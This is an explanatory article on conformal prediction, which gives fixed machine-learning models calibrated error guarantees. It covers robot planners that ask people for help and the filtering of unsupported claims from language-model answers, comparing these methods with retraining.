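# Calibrated guarantees for pre-trained models without retraining, and how they compare with training for reliability

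## How a calibration set gives a fixed model a guarantee

A calibrated guarantee is an upper limit on how often a machine-learning system will err. To obtain one, an engineer compares a finished model's outputs with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples and uses the results to set a threshold. The engineer leaves the model unchanged and adds a rule around it, such as returning a short list of candidate answers instead of one, or sending unclear cases to a person. The best-known family of such rules is called conformal prediction. Under one assumption about the data, its error limit holds for any model, including a very poor one.

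The alternative is *retraining*, which here means any change to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) after pre-training, including fine-tuning on new examples and reinforcement learning. Retraining can improve a system in ways that no rule applied outside the model can, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on errors. A *fixed model* is one whose weights stay unchanged. We start with the surprising claim that such a model can be arbitrarily bad and still have a guarantee.

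Most models already output probabilities that look like error rates. An image classifier assigns one to every label, and a language model can do the same for a list of options. But if the classifier gives "fox squirrel" a probability of 0.92, there is no reason to expect such answers to be wrong 8% of the time in a new use. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) treats these probabilities only as a heuristic, which may be overfit to the training data or unreliable in some other way.

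Conformal prediction lets a user choose a tolerable error rate, then calculates how much the model's output must widen to meet it. Testing the model on fresh examples only measures how often it is right. If it gets 83% of them right, a user who can tolerate 10% errors still has no way to reduce its errors to that level.

### The procedure

The commonly used version is *split conformal prediction*. It needs a *calibration set*, labelled examples that the engineer keeps out of training and uses only to set the threshold. Here n is the number of these examples and α is the error rate the user will tolerate.

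1. Choose a *nonconformity score*, a number that is larger the worse a candidate answer fits the input according to the model. For a classifier, a common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the candidate.
2. For each of the n calibration examples, compute the score of the correct answer. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take as the threshold the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
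4. For a new input, compute the score of every candidate answer and keep those at or below the threshold. The candidates that remain form the *prediction set*.

*Coverage* is the probability that the prediction set contains the correct answer, and the theorem is that coverage is at least 1 − α.

With 500 calibration examples and a tolerated error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 451st smallest score, because 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, which rounds up to 451. If that score is 0.85, the system keeps every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. A photograph that gets 0.62 for fox squirrel, 0.21 for grey squirrel and 0.09 for marmot produces a set containing the two squirrels. A clearer photograph, with 0.97 on one label, produces a set containing only that label.

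The slightly fussy formula in step 3 has a simple reading. With the 451st score as the threshold, 49 of the 500 calibration examples lie above it, so the rule would have missed the correct answer 49 times. Now count the new, unseen example as a miss too, just in case. That makes 50 misses in 501, a shade under 10%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that the two descriptions agree in general: the procedure picks the lowest threshold whose miss rate on the calibration set is at most α − (1−α)/n, and the small subtraction pays for the example nobody has seen yet. (An extension, conformal risk control, runs the same kind of count with other losses in place of misses.)

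### Why the coverage holds

The guarantee assumes only *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the examples carries no information. Formally, any reordering leaves their joint probability distribution the same. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite pile. If a company shuffles 10,000 old support tickets, has staff label the first 500 and runs its system on the rest, the tickets are exchangeable but not independent, because a ticket that has come up cannot come up again. Daily temperatures are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would destroy the resemblance between neighbouring days.

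The proof uses the n calibration scores and one more, the still unknown score of the correct answer to the new input. Given that the examples are exchangeable, the n + 1 scores are too, because the same fixed function produces them all. We assume for now that no two scores are equal and rank them from smallest to largest. Exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places, so the chance that it falls in one of the first k is k/(n+1).

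The correct answer's score is among the k smallest of the n+1 scores exactly when it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. With k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, that calibration score is the threshold, and the prediction set contains the correct answer exactly when the answer's score does not exceed it. So coverage equals ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α. In the example, it is 451/501, or 90.02%.

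Tied scores can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1), so the sets are about as large as the model's errors require. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the scores breaks any ties.

The argument requires a scoring function that was fixed without using the calibration examples, so it fails if the engineer computes the threshold from training examples. A model usually fits its training data better than new data, so the training scores and the threshold would be too low, and the sets would miss the correct answer too often. For the same reason, the calibration examples must be exchangeable with the new ones even after taking the pre-training data into account, a condition that Angelopoulos and colleagues state explicitly. This is a practical concern for a language model trained on a large part of the public web, because a calibration set made from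 a well-known public benchmark may already be in the training data, while future inputs are not.

### The same idea with and without refitting

Early forms of conformal prediction used no held-out data but required a lot of computation. In *Learning by Transduction* (a 1998 conference paper, online since 2013), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik addressed a gap in support-vector machines, a classification method that worked well in practice but gave no usable estimate of how far to trust a given prediction. They added the unlabelled example to the data under each possible label in turn, refitted the model, and measured how unusual the example looked. In a test of telling handwritten 2s from 7s, with 800 training digits and 100 test digits, a classifier built to maximise this new measure of confidence made five errors and the ordinary support-vector machine made one, so they kept the ordinary machine's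 predictions and attached the confidence measure to those.

Refitting a large neural network once per candidate label is impractical. In 2002, Papadopoulos, Proedrou, Vovk and Gammerman introduced the split version, which fits the model once and uses separate data to set the threshold. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" on December 1, 2003, while he was writing a book on the subject with Vovk and Gammerman. The older procedure, now called full conformal prediction, makes better use of scarce data because every example serves for both fitting and calibration. This advantage matters little when someone else has already trained the model.

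### What the model's quality still decides

The proof does not depend on the model's accuracy. It uses only the order of the scores, and even a worthless score function produces an order. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robots That Ask For Help* that the coverage of their robot planner, which uses a language model, holds however inaccurate the language model's probabilities are.

The model's quality affects the size of the prediction sets. Suppose the scores are random noise and there are 1,000 possible labels. Each label, right or wrong, then has about a 90% chance of falling below the threshold, so a typical set holds about 900 labels unrelated to the picture. Such sets satisfy the theorem but are useless. An accurate model with sensible probabilities will often return one label at the same 90% coverage. Coverage alone is therefore weak evidence that a system is good, because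 the procedure would give the same coverage with a bad model. Set size is a better measure, as is the share of cases handed over in a system that refers unclear cases to people.

The choice of score matters for the same reason, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the most important decision in applying the method. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, using one minus a label's probability as the score would give the smallest sets on average of any method with the required coverage. But Angelopoulos and Bates point out that sets built with this score tend to miss the correct label too often on hard kinds of input and too rarely on easy ones. A common alternative score is the total probability of the labels from the most likely down to the candidate.

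When the answer is a quantity, such as a price, the simplest score is the distance between the candidate answer and the model's prediction. This score gives every input an interval of the same width. Dividing the distance by an estimate of how noisy the quantity is at that input makes the interval narrower for easy inputs and wider for hard ones. The same coverage theorem applies to all of these scores.

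Retraining a model changes its score function, so the old threshold no longer supports the guarantee. Whoever retrains the model has to compute a new threshold on examples that the retraining did not use. If the retrained model is more accurate, its prediction sets will usually be smaller, but the guarantee will be the same.

### The coverage of one particular threshold

The rank argument averages over the random draw of both the new input and the calibration set, so it gives a *marginal guarantee*, one that holds on average over both. But engineers usually compute a deployed system's threshold once and apply it to every later input. If the calibration set happened to contain unusually easy examples, the threshold is too low for as long as the system uses it. Cherian (2024) illustrates this worry in the blog post *On conformal prediction* with an imaginary university admissions officer, who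 has been promised a range for each applicant's final grades. She asks how much the coverage from her own set of past students could differ from the advertised level.

There is an exact answer when the examples are independent draws from one source and the scores have no ties. Replace each score by the share of all future scores that lie below it. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model and whatever the data. The coverage of the threshold is then simply the k-th smallest of n evenly spread random numbers, and this quantity follows a well-known law, the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Both Ren and colleagues and Angelopoulos and Bates give it in this form and credit it to Vovk. (Cherian's post prints the first parameter two too low, but the average coverage it goes on to derive agrees with the other two.)

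With 500 calibration examples and a 10% error rate, true coverage follows a Beta(451, 50) distribution, which has a mean of 0.900 and a standard deviation of about 0.013. Roughly nine calibration sets in ten will give a true coverage between 88% and 92%. A little under half will fall below the 90% target, since the guarantee of "at least 90%" applies to the average over calibration sets and not to each individual system.

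| Calibration examples | Tolerated error | Score used as threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 91st smallest | 0.901 | 0.030 |
| 500 | 10% | 451st smallest | 0.900 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 901st smallest | 0.900 | 0.009 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 999th smallest (the largest) | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. The spread in coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. Duchi (2025) notes in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* that this is about as precisely as a given predictor's coverage can be estimated from n examples, so a better way of choosing the threshold will not avoid this limit.

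An engineer can aim for a stronger guarantee, that coverage reaches the target with high probability for the calibration set in hand. Stating it requires two numbers, the error rate and the probability that the calibration set is a bad one, with coverage below the target. (An older paper, *Hedging predictions in machine learning* by Gammerman and Vovk, similarly distinguishes results about a general rule, which usually need two such numbers, from results about a single prediction, which need one.) Ren and colleagues seek this stronger guarantee for their robots. They use 400 calibration examples, allow a 1% chance of a bad calibration set, and lower the error rate in the formula until the Beta distribution gives the coverage they want.

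In the running example, the tightening means running the procedure with an error rate of 7% instead of 10%. The threshold moves from the 451st score to the 466th. Average coverage rises to 93%, and the chance that true coverage lies below 90% drops from nearly one half to under 1%. The sets also become somewhat larger. I think this tradeoff is worthwhile for someone signing off a deployment, since the system will run on one threshold rather than an average of many.

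A looser bound can be computed without the Beta distribution. Duchi gives an elementary proof that coverage is at least 1 − α − γ with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nγ²), for any margin γ. With 500 examples, a 10% error rate and 99% probability, this bound guarantees coverage of about 83%, while the exact Beta distribution guarantees about 87%.

Cherian concludes from this that most of the benefit comes from holding out data and choosing a good score, and that the theorem's exactness is a minor adjustment. Using the plain 90% point of the calibration scores (the 450th of 500) without the conformal correction would give average coverage of 89.8% instead of 90.02%. That difference is a fifth of a percentage point, while luck in the calibration set moves coverage by more than a full point either way. Cherian's conclusion seems right for moderate error rates and a decent number of examples,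 but it stops being right when errors must be rare.

### Rare errors need many examples

With 100 examples and a target error rate of 1%, the plain 99% point is the 99th smallest score. Its average coverage is 99/101, so the error rate is about 2%, double the target. The conformal rule takes the 100th smallest score instead, which gives average coverage of 100/101 and meets the target. Cherian also observes that this correction matters most for extreme thresholds and small calibration sets.

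A lower error rate requires a larger calibration set. With 100 examples and an error rate of 0.5%, the threshold should be the 101st smallest score, but there are only 100. The threshold therefore becomes infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer, which makes coverage trivially 100%. For the threshold to be an actual score, ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ must be no larger than n, which means n ≥ 1/α − 1. An error rate of 10% needs at least 9 examples, 1% needs 99, one in a thousand needs 999, and one in a million needs 999,999. Somebody has to check that each example's label is correct.

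Those are bare minimums. At 999 examples and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the largest calibration score, so one odd or mislabelled example can set it. The true error rate then varies between calibration sets by about as much as the target, as the last row of the table shows, and in about one case in seven it is more than double the target. A user who wants the one-in-a-thousand limit to hold with 99% probability, and not only on average, needs at least about 4,600 examples. No assumption about the model will reduce these numbers, because the proof doesn't use the model. This is a limitation for safety work, where people often care most about errors they hope to see less than once in a thousand uses.

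### Calibrated confidence is a different property

"Calibrated" also has an older meaning, which concerns the probabilities a model attaches to its answers. A model has *calibrated confidence* if its stated probabilities match how often it is correct, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighting each group by its size.

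Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. Its confidence is 90% on 600 of them, and it gets 480 (80%) of those right. Its confidence is 60% on the other 400, and it gets 240 (60%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Neither property implies the other. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. A badly overconfident model can have a high ECE, and a conformal threshold will still give it 90% coverage, because the proof depends only on the order of the scores. People can lower the ECE by retraining the model or by *recalibration*, which uses held-out data to fit a function that maps the fixed model's confidence to a corrected value.

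Coverage and calibrated confidence also serve different decisions. Coverage limits the error rate of a policy over many uses, while calibrated confidence gives a number for the answer at hand, or at least for answers of similar confidence, which a doctor or an operator can weigh against the consequences of a mistake. When a procedure with 90% coverage returns a set with a single label, that label does not necessarily have a 90% chance of being right, because the 90% is an average over all inputs, including those that produced large sets. As Duchi recounts, no procedure of this kind can give useful coverage for each individual input without further assumptions about the data.

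Published work can use these terms differently. Ren and colleagues use "calibrated confidence" to mean that their robot, with human help, completes its task at a rate the user has set. In the terms above, this is a coverage guarantee, and it would hold even if all the planner's probabilities were very inaccurate.

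## A robot planner that asks for help when its options are unclear

KnowNo, a robot planner by Ren and colleagues, was to their knowledge the first language-model planner to use conformal prediction. Such a planner takes an instruction and a text description of the scene, then generates the robot's next step. Instructions often leave out details. If the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, "Place the bowl in the microwave" doesn't specify which to use, and the metal one could start a fire. KnowNo leaves the language model unchanged and adds a rule for when the robot should stop and ask for help.

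### From an instruction to a short list

Conformal prediction needs a finite list of candidates with a score for each, but a language model can word the next step in countless ways. KnowNo solves this with two prompts. The first shows the model a few worked examples and asks for four different next steps. The software then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. The second prompt asks the model to answer with the letter of the correct option, and the probabilities it assigns to the letters A to E are the scores.

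Scoring each option by the probability of its whole sentence would be simpler, but it favors short options regardless of merit, because the probability shrinks with every added word. Ren and colleagues tried this on instructions with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks", where the options differed most in length. Scoring by sentence kept an average of 4.06 of the five options, and the robot asked for help every time. Scoring by each option's letter kept an average of 2.17, and the robot asked for help in 79% of cases.

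Marking the correct option in the 400 calibration scenarios took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for multi-step tasks. In a new scenario, the planner keeps the options that pass the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, usually as a question in ordinary language.

### From coverage to completed tasks

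Coverage concerns the list of options, and the user cares about the task. To connect the two, Ren and colleagues assume that a person who gets a question always picks the correct option if the list contains it. Let ε be the failure rate that the user tolerates. A new scenario can then go one of three ways:

- The list contains only the correct option, and the robot carries it out.
- The list contains the correct option among others, and the person picks it.
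- The list lacks the correct option. If one option is left, the robot does the wrong thing, and if several are left, the person sees that none is right and stops the robot.

The task fails only when the list lacks the correct option, and conformal prediction limits the probability of this to ε, so the robot succeeds in at least 1 − ε of scenarios. The fifth option, "an option not listed here", ensures that one option is always correct. When all four of the model's suggestions are wrong, the fifth is the correct answer, and a person who sees it on the list supplies the action.

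An instruction can be ambiguous even when only one option is left on the robot's list. In one published example, a person asks the robot to put the soda in the drawer, and there are two drawers. The language model favoured top drawers, so only the top drawer passed the threshold and the robot did not ask for help. The person did mean the top drawer, so the trial counted as a success.

### Plans with several steps

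A robot that sorts three objects makes three decisions, and its earlier choices shape the situations it meets later, so the steps are not independent draws from one source. If each step were calibrated separately to 75% coverage, the whole task might succeed as rarely as 25% of the time. Guaranteeing 75% for the whole task this way would require an error rate of about 8% at each step, which is stricter than necessary when the same hard scenarios cause most of the errors.

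KnowNo instead treats a whole task as one calibration example. A person labels the correct option at every step, with all the earlier steps done correctly. The task's score is one minus the lowest probability the model gave to any correct option. If the correct options had probabilities of 0.80, 0.45 and 0.90, the score is 0.55. Ranking the 400 scores gives a single threshold in the usual way. If that threshold is 0.70, the planner keeps each option with a probability of at least 0.30 at every step of a new task.

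The planner doesn't need to see the later steps in advance, because the lowest of several numbers is at least 0.30 exactly when all of them are. So with probability at least 1 − ε, the correct option is on the list at every step. This guarantee holds even though the calibration tasks contain only situations that follow correct actions. A robot that has made a mistake may meet other situations, but it can only reach them after a step whose list missed the correct option, and that task is already counted as a failure in the limit.

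Longer tasks have more chances to contain a doubtful step, so the threshold loosens and the lists of options grow at every step, including the easy ones. When a step has several acceptable answers, such as a Coke or a Sprite, calibration uses the one the model scores as most likely. The proof for multi-step tasks then requires the person to choose the acceptable option that the model ranks highest, so KnowNo shows the options in ranked order. This is an odd requirement when the person prefers a lower-ranked option.

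### What the trials found

The simulated trials used a robot arm and a table with three blocks and three bowls. The instructions were vague about an object's name, a number or a position. Each method had 200 trials for each kind of vagueness, with a target of 85% success. KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. A simpler rule adds up the model's probabilities, from the most likely option down, until the total passes a chosen level. It did not hit the target consistently, because nothing ensures that the probabilities are accurate. Prompting the model to name the plausible options gave only 35% success on vague positions. KnowNo asked for help in 18% of cases with unusual names (such as "receptacle" for a bowl), 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers.

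In a hardware test, a robot arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's tastes, only some of which were given in the prompt. The target success rate was 75% for the whole task. KnowNo completed 74% of its 50 trials, while the same planner without help completed 38%. Ren and colleagues also tuned the simpler rule until its planning success matched KnowNo's in simulation. In 50 hardware trials, that rule completed 72% of tasks and asked for help at 72% of steps, whereas KnowNo asked at 58%.

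Fifty trials are too few to confirm the guarantee. The robot succeeded in about three-quarters of them, with a standard error of about six percentage points, so the result can't distinguish a planner that meets the 75% target from one that succeeds 68% of the time. The *help rate*, the share of steps at which the robot asks for help, also understates the burden on the user. The robot asked at 58% of steps, but it asked at least once in 92% of tasks.

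The last setting was an office kitchen, where a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away objects. It chose a correct plan in 87% of cases, against a target of 85%. The guarantee did not cover the robot's movements, which it carried out correctly only about 86% of the time, so it finished only 76% of its tasks.

### Changing the model under the rule

The kitchen scenarios also provide a small natural experiment on retraining. The original language model was Google's PaLM-2L. Ren and colleagues repeated the planning, without the physical robot, using a version of PaLM-2L fine-tuned to follow instructions and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The comparison is about the effect of changing the model, so it is still useful even though newer models have long since overtaken all three.

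Both replacements met the target. Instruction tuning mostly removed lists of three or four options, so the average list length fell from 2.22 to 1.86, but the robot asked for help just as often. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E and avoid A and B, and calibration compensated with longer lists and more questions. Since GPT-3.5 is a different model, not a retrained PaLM-2L, only the comparison between the two PaLM-2L versions is evidence about retraining. Ren and colleagues also tried to fine-tune an older model, GPT-3, on their scenarios, but it overfitted every time, even with thousands of examples.

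Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, give much better evidence. They fine-tuned a small language model, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, to steer an agent through a grid world of keys, balls and boxes, and then applied KnowNo's multi-step calibration. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct action. Their version adds a penalty for lists with more than one entry:

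loss = ordinary loss + λ × [correct action is on the list] × max(p − δ, 0)

Here p is the probability of the strongest wrong action, δ is the lowest probability an action needs to be on the list, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise (training uses a smooth approximation). The penalty therefore applies only when the list contains both the correct action and a wrong one. While the model is still wrong, only the ordinary loss applies. Training recomputes δ at regular intervals because the right cut-off changes as the model does.

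| Planner's model | Target | Measured success of plans | Average list length | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L | 85% | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
| PaLM-2L, instruction-tuned | 85% | 86% | 1.86 | 67% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 87% | 2.50 | 86% |
| Gemma 3, pre-trained | 95% | 100% | 6.00 | 100% |
| Gemma 3, ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 98.7% | 1.14 | 12.7% |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuning with the penalty | 95% | 98.7% | 1.11 | 9.7% |

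The pre-trained Gemma model was so often confidently wrong that every list contained all six possible actions, so it met its target by leaving every decision to a person. Ordinary fine-tuning cut the help rate from 100% to 12.7%, and adding the penalty cut it to 9.7%. The share of missions the agent finished without asking a question rose from zero to 41% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 50% with the penalty. Most of the gain came from making the model better at the task, and the penalty added a smaller improvement. Measured success was well above the 95% target for both fine-tuned versions, so they may be able to meet it with fewer questions.

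Wang and colleagues use a calibration set to keep δ up to date during fine-tuning. By the end of fine-tuning, the model has adapted to that set, so a deployed planner needs a new calibration set.

### Uncertainty about the movement

Later work extends the method from the plan to the robot's movements. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) starts with a control policy trained to imitate human demonstrations. The policy proposes ten movement sequences, and a learned simulator predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, describes the outcomes in words and then assigns probabilities to the descriptions and to "none of the above". Conformal prediction uses these probabilities to select a shortlist of options. If the shortlist contains only one movement sequence, the robot executes it, and if it contains several options, the robot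 asks what the user meant. If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes the controls, and the correction becomes training data for a small add-on model.

Their score uses the lowest probability of *any* correct option at any step, so a list must include every acceptable reading of the instruction to count as correct. This makes the robot more likely to ask in cases like the soda and the two drawers. They also shorten the lists without retraining the vision-language model, by having it first list what the user might want and how likely each possibility is, then judge which option suits each one. Prompting the model to reason step by step instead often led the robot to ask for clarification nearly every time.

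In a task with a cup and two bins, human input took up 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when disagreement among several policies triggered the request. However, the calibration set had only 80 scenarios. At that size, with a target of 85%, true coverage has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, and a test on 40 scenarios is too small to detect a shortfall of that size.

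Some robot models have no list of options to choose from. A *vision-language-action model* goes straight from camera images and an instruction to motor commands, and its errors often build up gradually. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) compared two ways of deciding when such a model should ask for help. One was a conformal threshold on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities. The other was a small network trained on step-by-step human labels. In failed episodes, the trained network triggered a request for help at 47% of steps and the threshold at 12%. In successful episodes, the figures were 4.7% and 3.1%. This result is stronger evidence against entropy as a score than against calibration, because an engineer can also calibrate a threshold on the trained network's output.

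Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, do something close to that. Their network predicts how far the robot's next action will be from an expert's, and the expert takes over whenever the prediction exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the whole system on calibration tasks at each candidate setting. They keep the settings with so few failures that a true failure rate above the limit is very unlikely, and choose the one with the fewest requests. (The procedure is a form of Learn then Test.)

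In simulation, 11 of 12 combinations of robot model and task suite met their target success rates, and the twelfth reached 78.9% against a target of 80%. Average help rates ranged from 21% to 49%, depending on the model. With the same amount of help, the model with the highest help rate succeeded 65.5% of the time when requests came at random moments and 72.0% when they came at the chosen moments. Some targets were low. On the longest tasks, where the target was 40%, that model completed 43% of tasks and called the expert at 66% of steps.

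The robot's weights stay fixed during deployment, but the system saves the expert's corrections in a memory that it consults later. These corrections can change the robot's behaviour, so Liu and colleagues recalibrate on fresh tasks after every update. A team that edits a prompt or adds documents to a database also needs to recalibrate, even if it leaves the weights alone.

### Whether people choose correctly

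KnowNo's guarantee holds only if the person asked for help always picks the correct option when it is on the list. Ren and colleagues made this assumption in their experiments and name it as a limitation. In tasks with one step, a less reliable person lowers the success rate by at most the help rate times the person's error rate when asked. In the kitchen, where the help rate was 67%, a person who answers wrongly one time in ten could lower planning success from 87% to about 80%. With a help rate of 10%, the same person would lower it by at most one percentage point. Retraining that reduces the number of questions therefore also makes the system less dependent on the person's judgement.

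*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) contrasts two idealised users of a prediction set. An expert verifier recognises the correct answer whenever the set contains it, so their accuracy equals the set's coverage, whatever the set's size. A random guesser picks a member at random, so their accuracy falls as the set grows. KnowNo's proof assumes that the person helping the robot is an expert verifier, but real people fall somewhere in between. Hullman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined, because nothing in the set indicates how to choose among its members.

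*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 paid participants and three labelling tasks. Some participants worked unaided, some saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw conformal sets with about the same coverage. Participants who saw conformal sets were the most accurate in all three tasks. But when naming the emotion in an online comment, they were right only 59% of the time, compared with 67% for the model alone. The sets contained the correct label about 92% of the time, so participants picked it from at most 64% of the sets that contained it.

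The length of the list mattered here too. When Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the sets for the same task from 2.49 to 2.77 labels on average, accuracy fell to 57%. A larger study, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), likewise found that people did better with smaller sets. Zhang and Kamali's *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) found that sets were no better than a single suggestion on easy images, and sometimes worse. Sets helped with unfamiliar images, especially when the sets were small.

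The 2023 study also found that people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could overrule it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows that forcing the choice can also cause errors, because someone who would have been right alone must be wrong if the set lacks the correct answer. The paper's method limits how often this happens, with some loss of average accuracy. KnowNo partly avoids the problem because a person who sees no correct option can stop the robot.

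These experiments probably understate how often people would answer a robot's questions correctly. Participants had to guess labels that other people had assigned, whereas someone who asks for a bowl usually knows which one they want. It seems reasonable to assume correct help when the robot asks what the user wants. The assumption is weaker for questions of fact, such as whether a particular bowl is microwave-safe, because the person may be no more likely than the model to be right.

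Calibration can account for human error if the person is part of the system being tested. Liu and colleagues count failures over whole tasks, including the steps the expert takes, so their threshold already allows for an expert who is sometimes wrong. But the expert in their experiments was another trained policy. With real people, someone would have to take part in every calibration task once for each candidate threshold, and the result would hold only for people who make mistakes at a similar rate.

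## Removing unsupported claims from a language model's answer

KnowNo's planner chose among five options, but there is no such list for a biography or a medical explanation, and a prediction set of several hundred biographies would not be useful. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduces *conformal factuality*, a method that makes an answer less specific by deleting claims. If a woman moved to Vienna in 1932, "She moved to Vienna in 1931" is wrong, but "She moved to Vienna" is right. Deleting the year makes the sentence fit more possible facts, just as adding labels to an image classifier's prediction set covers more possible answers. A calibration set can determine how much to delete.

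### Setting the threshold

1. A language model answers each calibration question, and a second prompt splits the answer into separate claims.
2. A scoring function gives each claim a number, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to be true.
3. A person labels every claim as true or false. For each answer, the engineer finds the lowest threshold at which all the claims scoring above it are true. This is simply the highest score of any false claim. (If the answer has no false claims, it is the lowest possible score.)
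4. The engineer sorts these n numbers and takes the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold for all future questions.
5. For a new question, the system deletes every claim at or below the threshold and joins the remaining claims into a text.

The proof works for any scoring function. Mohri and Hashimoto tried asking GPT-4 how confident it was in each claim. They also tried generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained the claim, which worked better. This second method relies on the fact that invented details tend to change from one answer to the next.

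Here is an invented answer with five claims:

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. | 0.98 | Yes |
| It opened in 1889. | 0.91 | Yes |
| Its structure is wrought iron. | 0.84 | Yes |
| Gustave Eiffel drew the first design himself. | 0.72 | No |
| Workers repaint it about every seven years. | 0.55 | Yes |

If this answer is in the calibration set, its number is 0.72, because any lower threshold would keep the false claim. A threshold of 0.72 also removes the true claim about repainting, which has an even lower score.

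Suppose there are 500 calibration answers, the tolerated error rate is 10%, and the 451st smallest number, which becomes the threshold, is 0.80. If the Eiffel Tower answer is new and unlabelled, the system keeps the first three claims and deletes the other two. With a threshold of 0.60, it would keep the false claim, and the whole answer would count as an error. With a threshold of 0.99, it would delete every claim, and the empty answer would count as correct because it contains no false claim.

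### What the guarantee covers

The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1−α, every claim left in the answer is correct. The proof applies the earlier rank argument to the highest score of any false claim in each answer. When that score is no higher than the threshold for the new answer, the system deletes all its false claims.

A 90% guarantee applies to whole answers, so an answer with 19 true claims and one false one is a failure. This is stricter than requiring 90% of claims to be true. Mohri and Hashimoto also prove a version in which only a chosen fraction of the remaining claims must be correct, but they found it gained little. The guarantee is also marginal, so answers about obscure subjects may fail more often than answers about famous ones.

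A claim is "correct" here if the labeller would find support for it in some reference, such as Wikipedia. The proof also assumes that joining the remaining claims into a text neither adds nor drops any claims. This assumption can fail because a language model usually does the joining. Users can check the text against the list of claims if both are shown side by side.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three collections: requests for biographies (FActScore), real search queries (Natural Questions) and competition mathematics (MATH). They labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier research. Before filtering, 25% to 30% of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On the search queries, filtering removed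 a quarter of the claims and raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. On mathematics, it produced about the same increase by removing a tenth of the claims.

Each calibration set had only 25 answers, so the share of correct answers varied between random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Its average was close to the target, as the theorem requires.

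### A level that depends on the question

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, address two weaknesses of the original method, which is more reliable on some topics than others and deletes too much. They show both problems with GPT-3.5-Turbo. When asked how often a person needs a shingles vaccine, the model gave a short, sensible answer, but a filter calibrated to 90% removed nearly all of it.

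Their first change replaces the single threshold with one that depends on features of the question and answer. They use quantile regression to fit the 90% point of the calibration scores as a function of these features, with an adjustment for the unseen example. The coverage guarantee then holds within each group of questions that the engineer specified in advance. In a test on biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, the single threshold gave different error rates for popular and rarely viewed pages. The fitted threshold made these rates similar by keeping more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones.

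The method also lets the required level vary. It uses separate data to estimate how strict the filter can be for each question while still keeping at least 70% of the claims, then reports that level with the answer. For the shingles question, the level was 63%, and the filter kept almost the whole answer. Across the medical questions, the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85%.

This makes the guarantee close to calibrated confidence. Among similar questions, answers given with a stated probability between 70% and 80% are entirely correct between 70% and 80% of the time. If an answer about a vaccine has a 63% chance of containing no error, the reader has little to act on but knows how far to trust it, whereas the fixed filter would have left only a fragment of the answer.

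Finally, Cherian and colleagues improve the scoring function by combining four existing scores, with weights chosen to keep the most claims after calibration. At a fixed level of 90%, this raised the average share of claims kept on the medical questions from 24% to 39%. The language model doesn't change, but the weights are trained on labelled data, so the final calibration needs separate examples.

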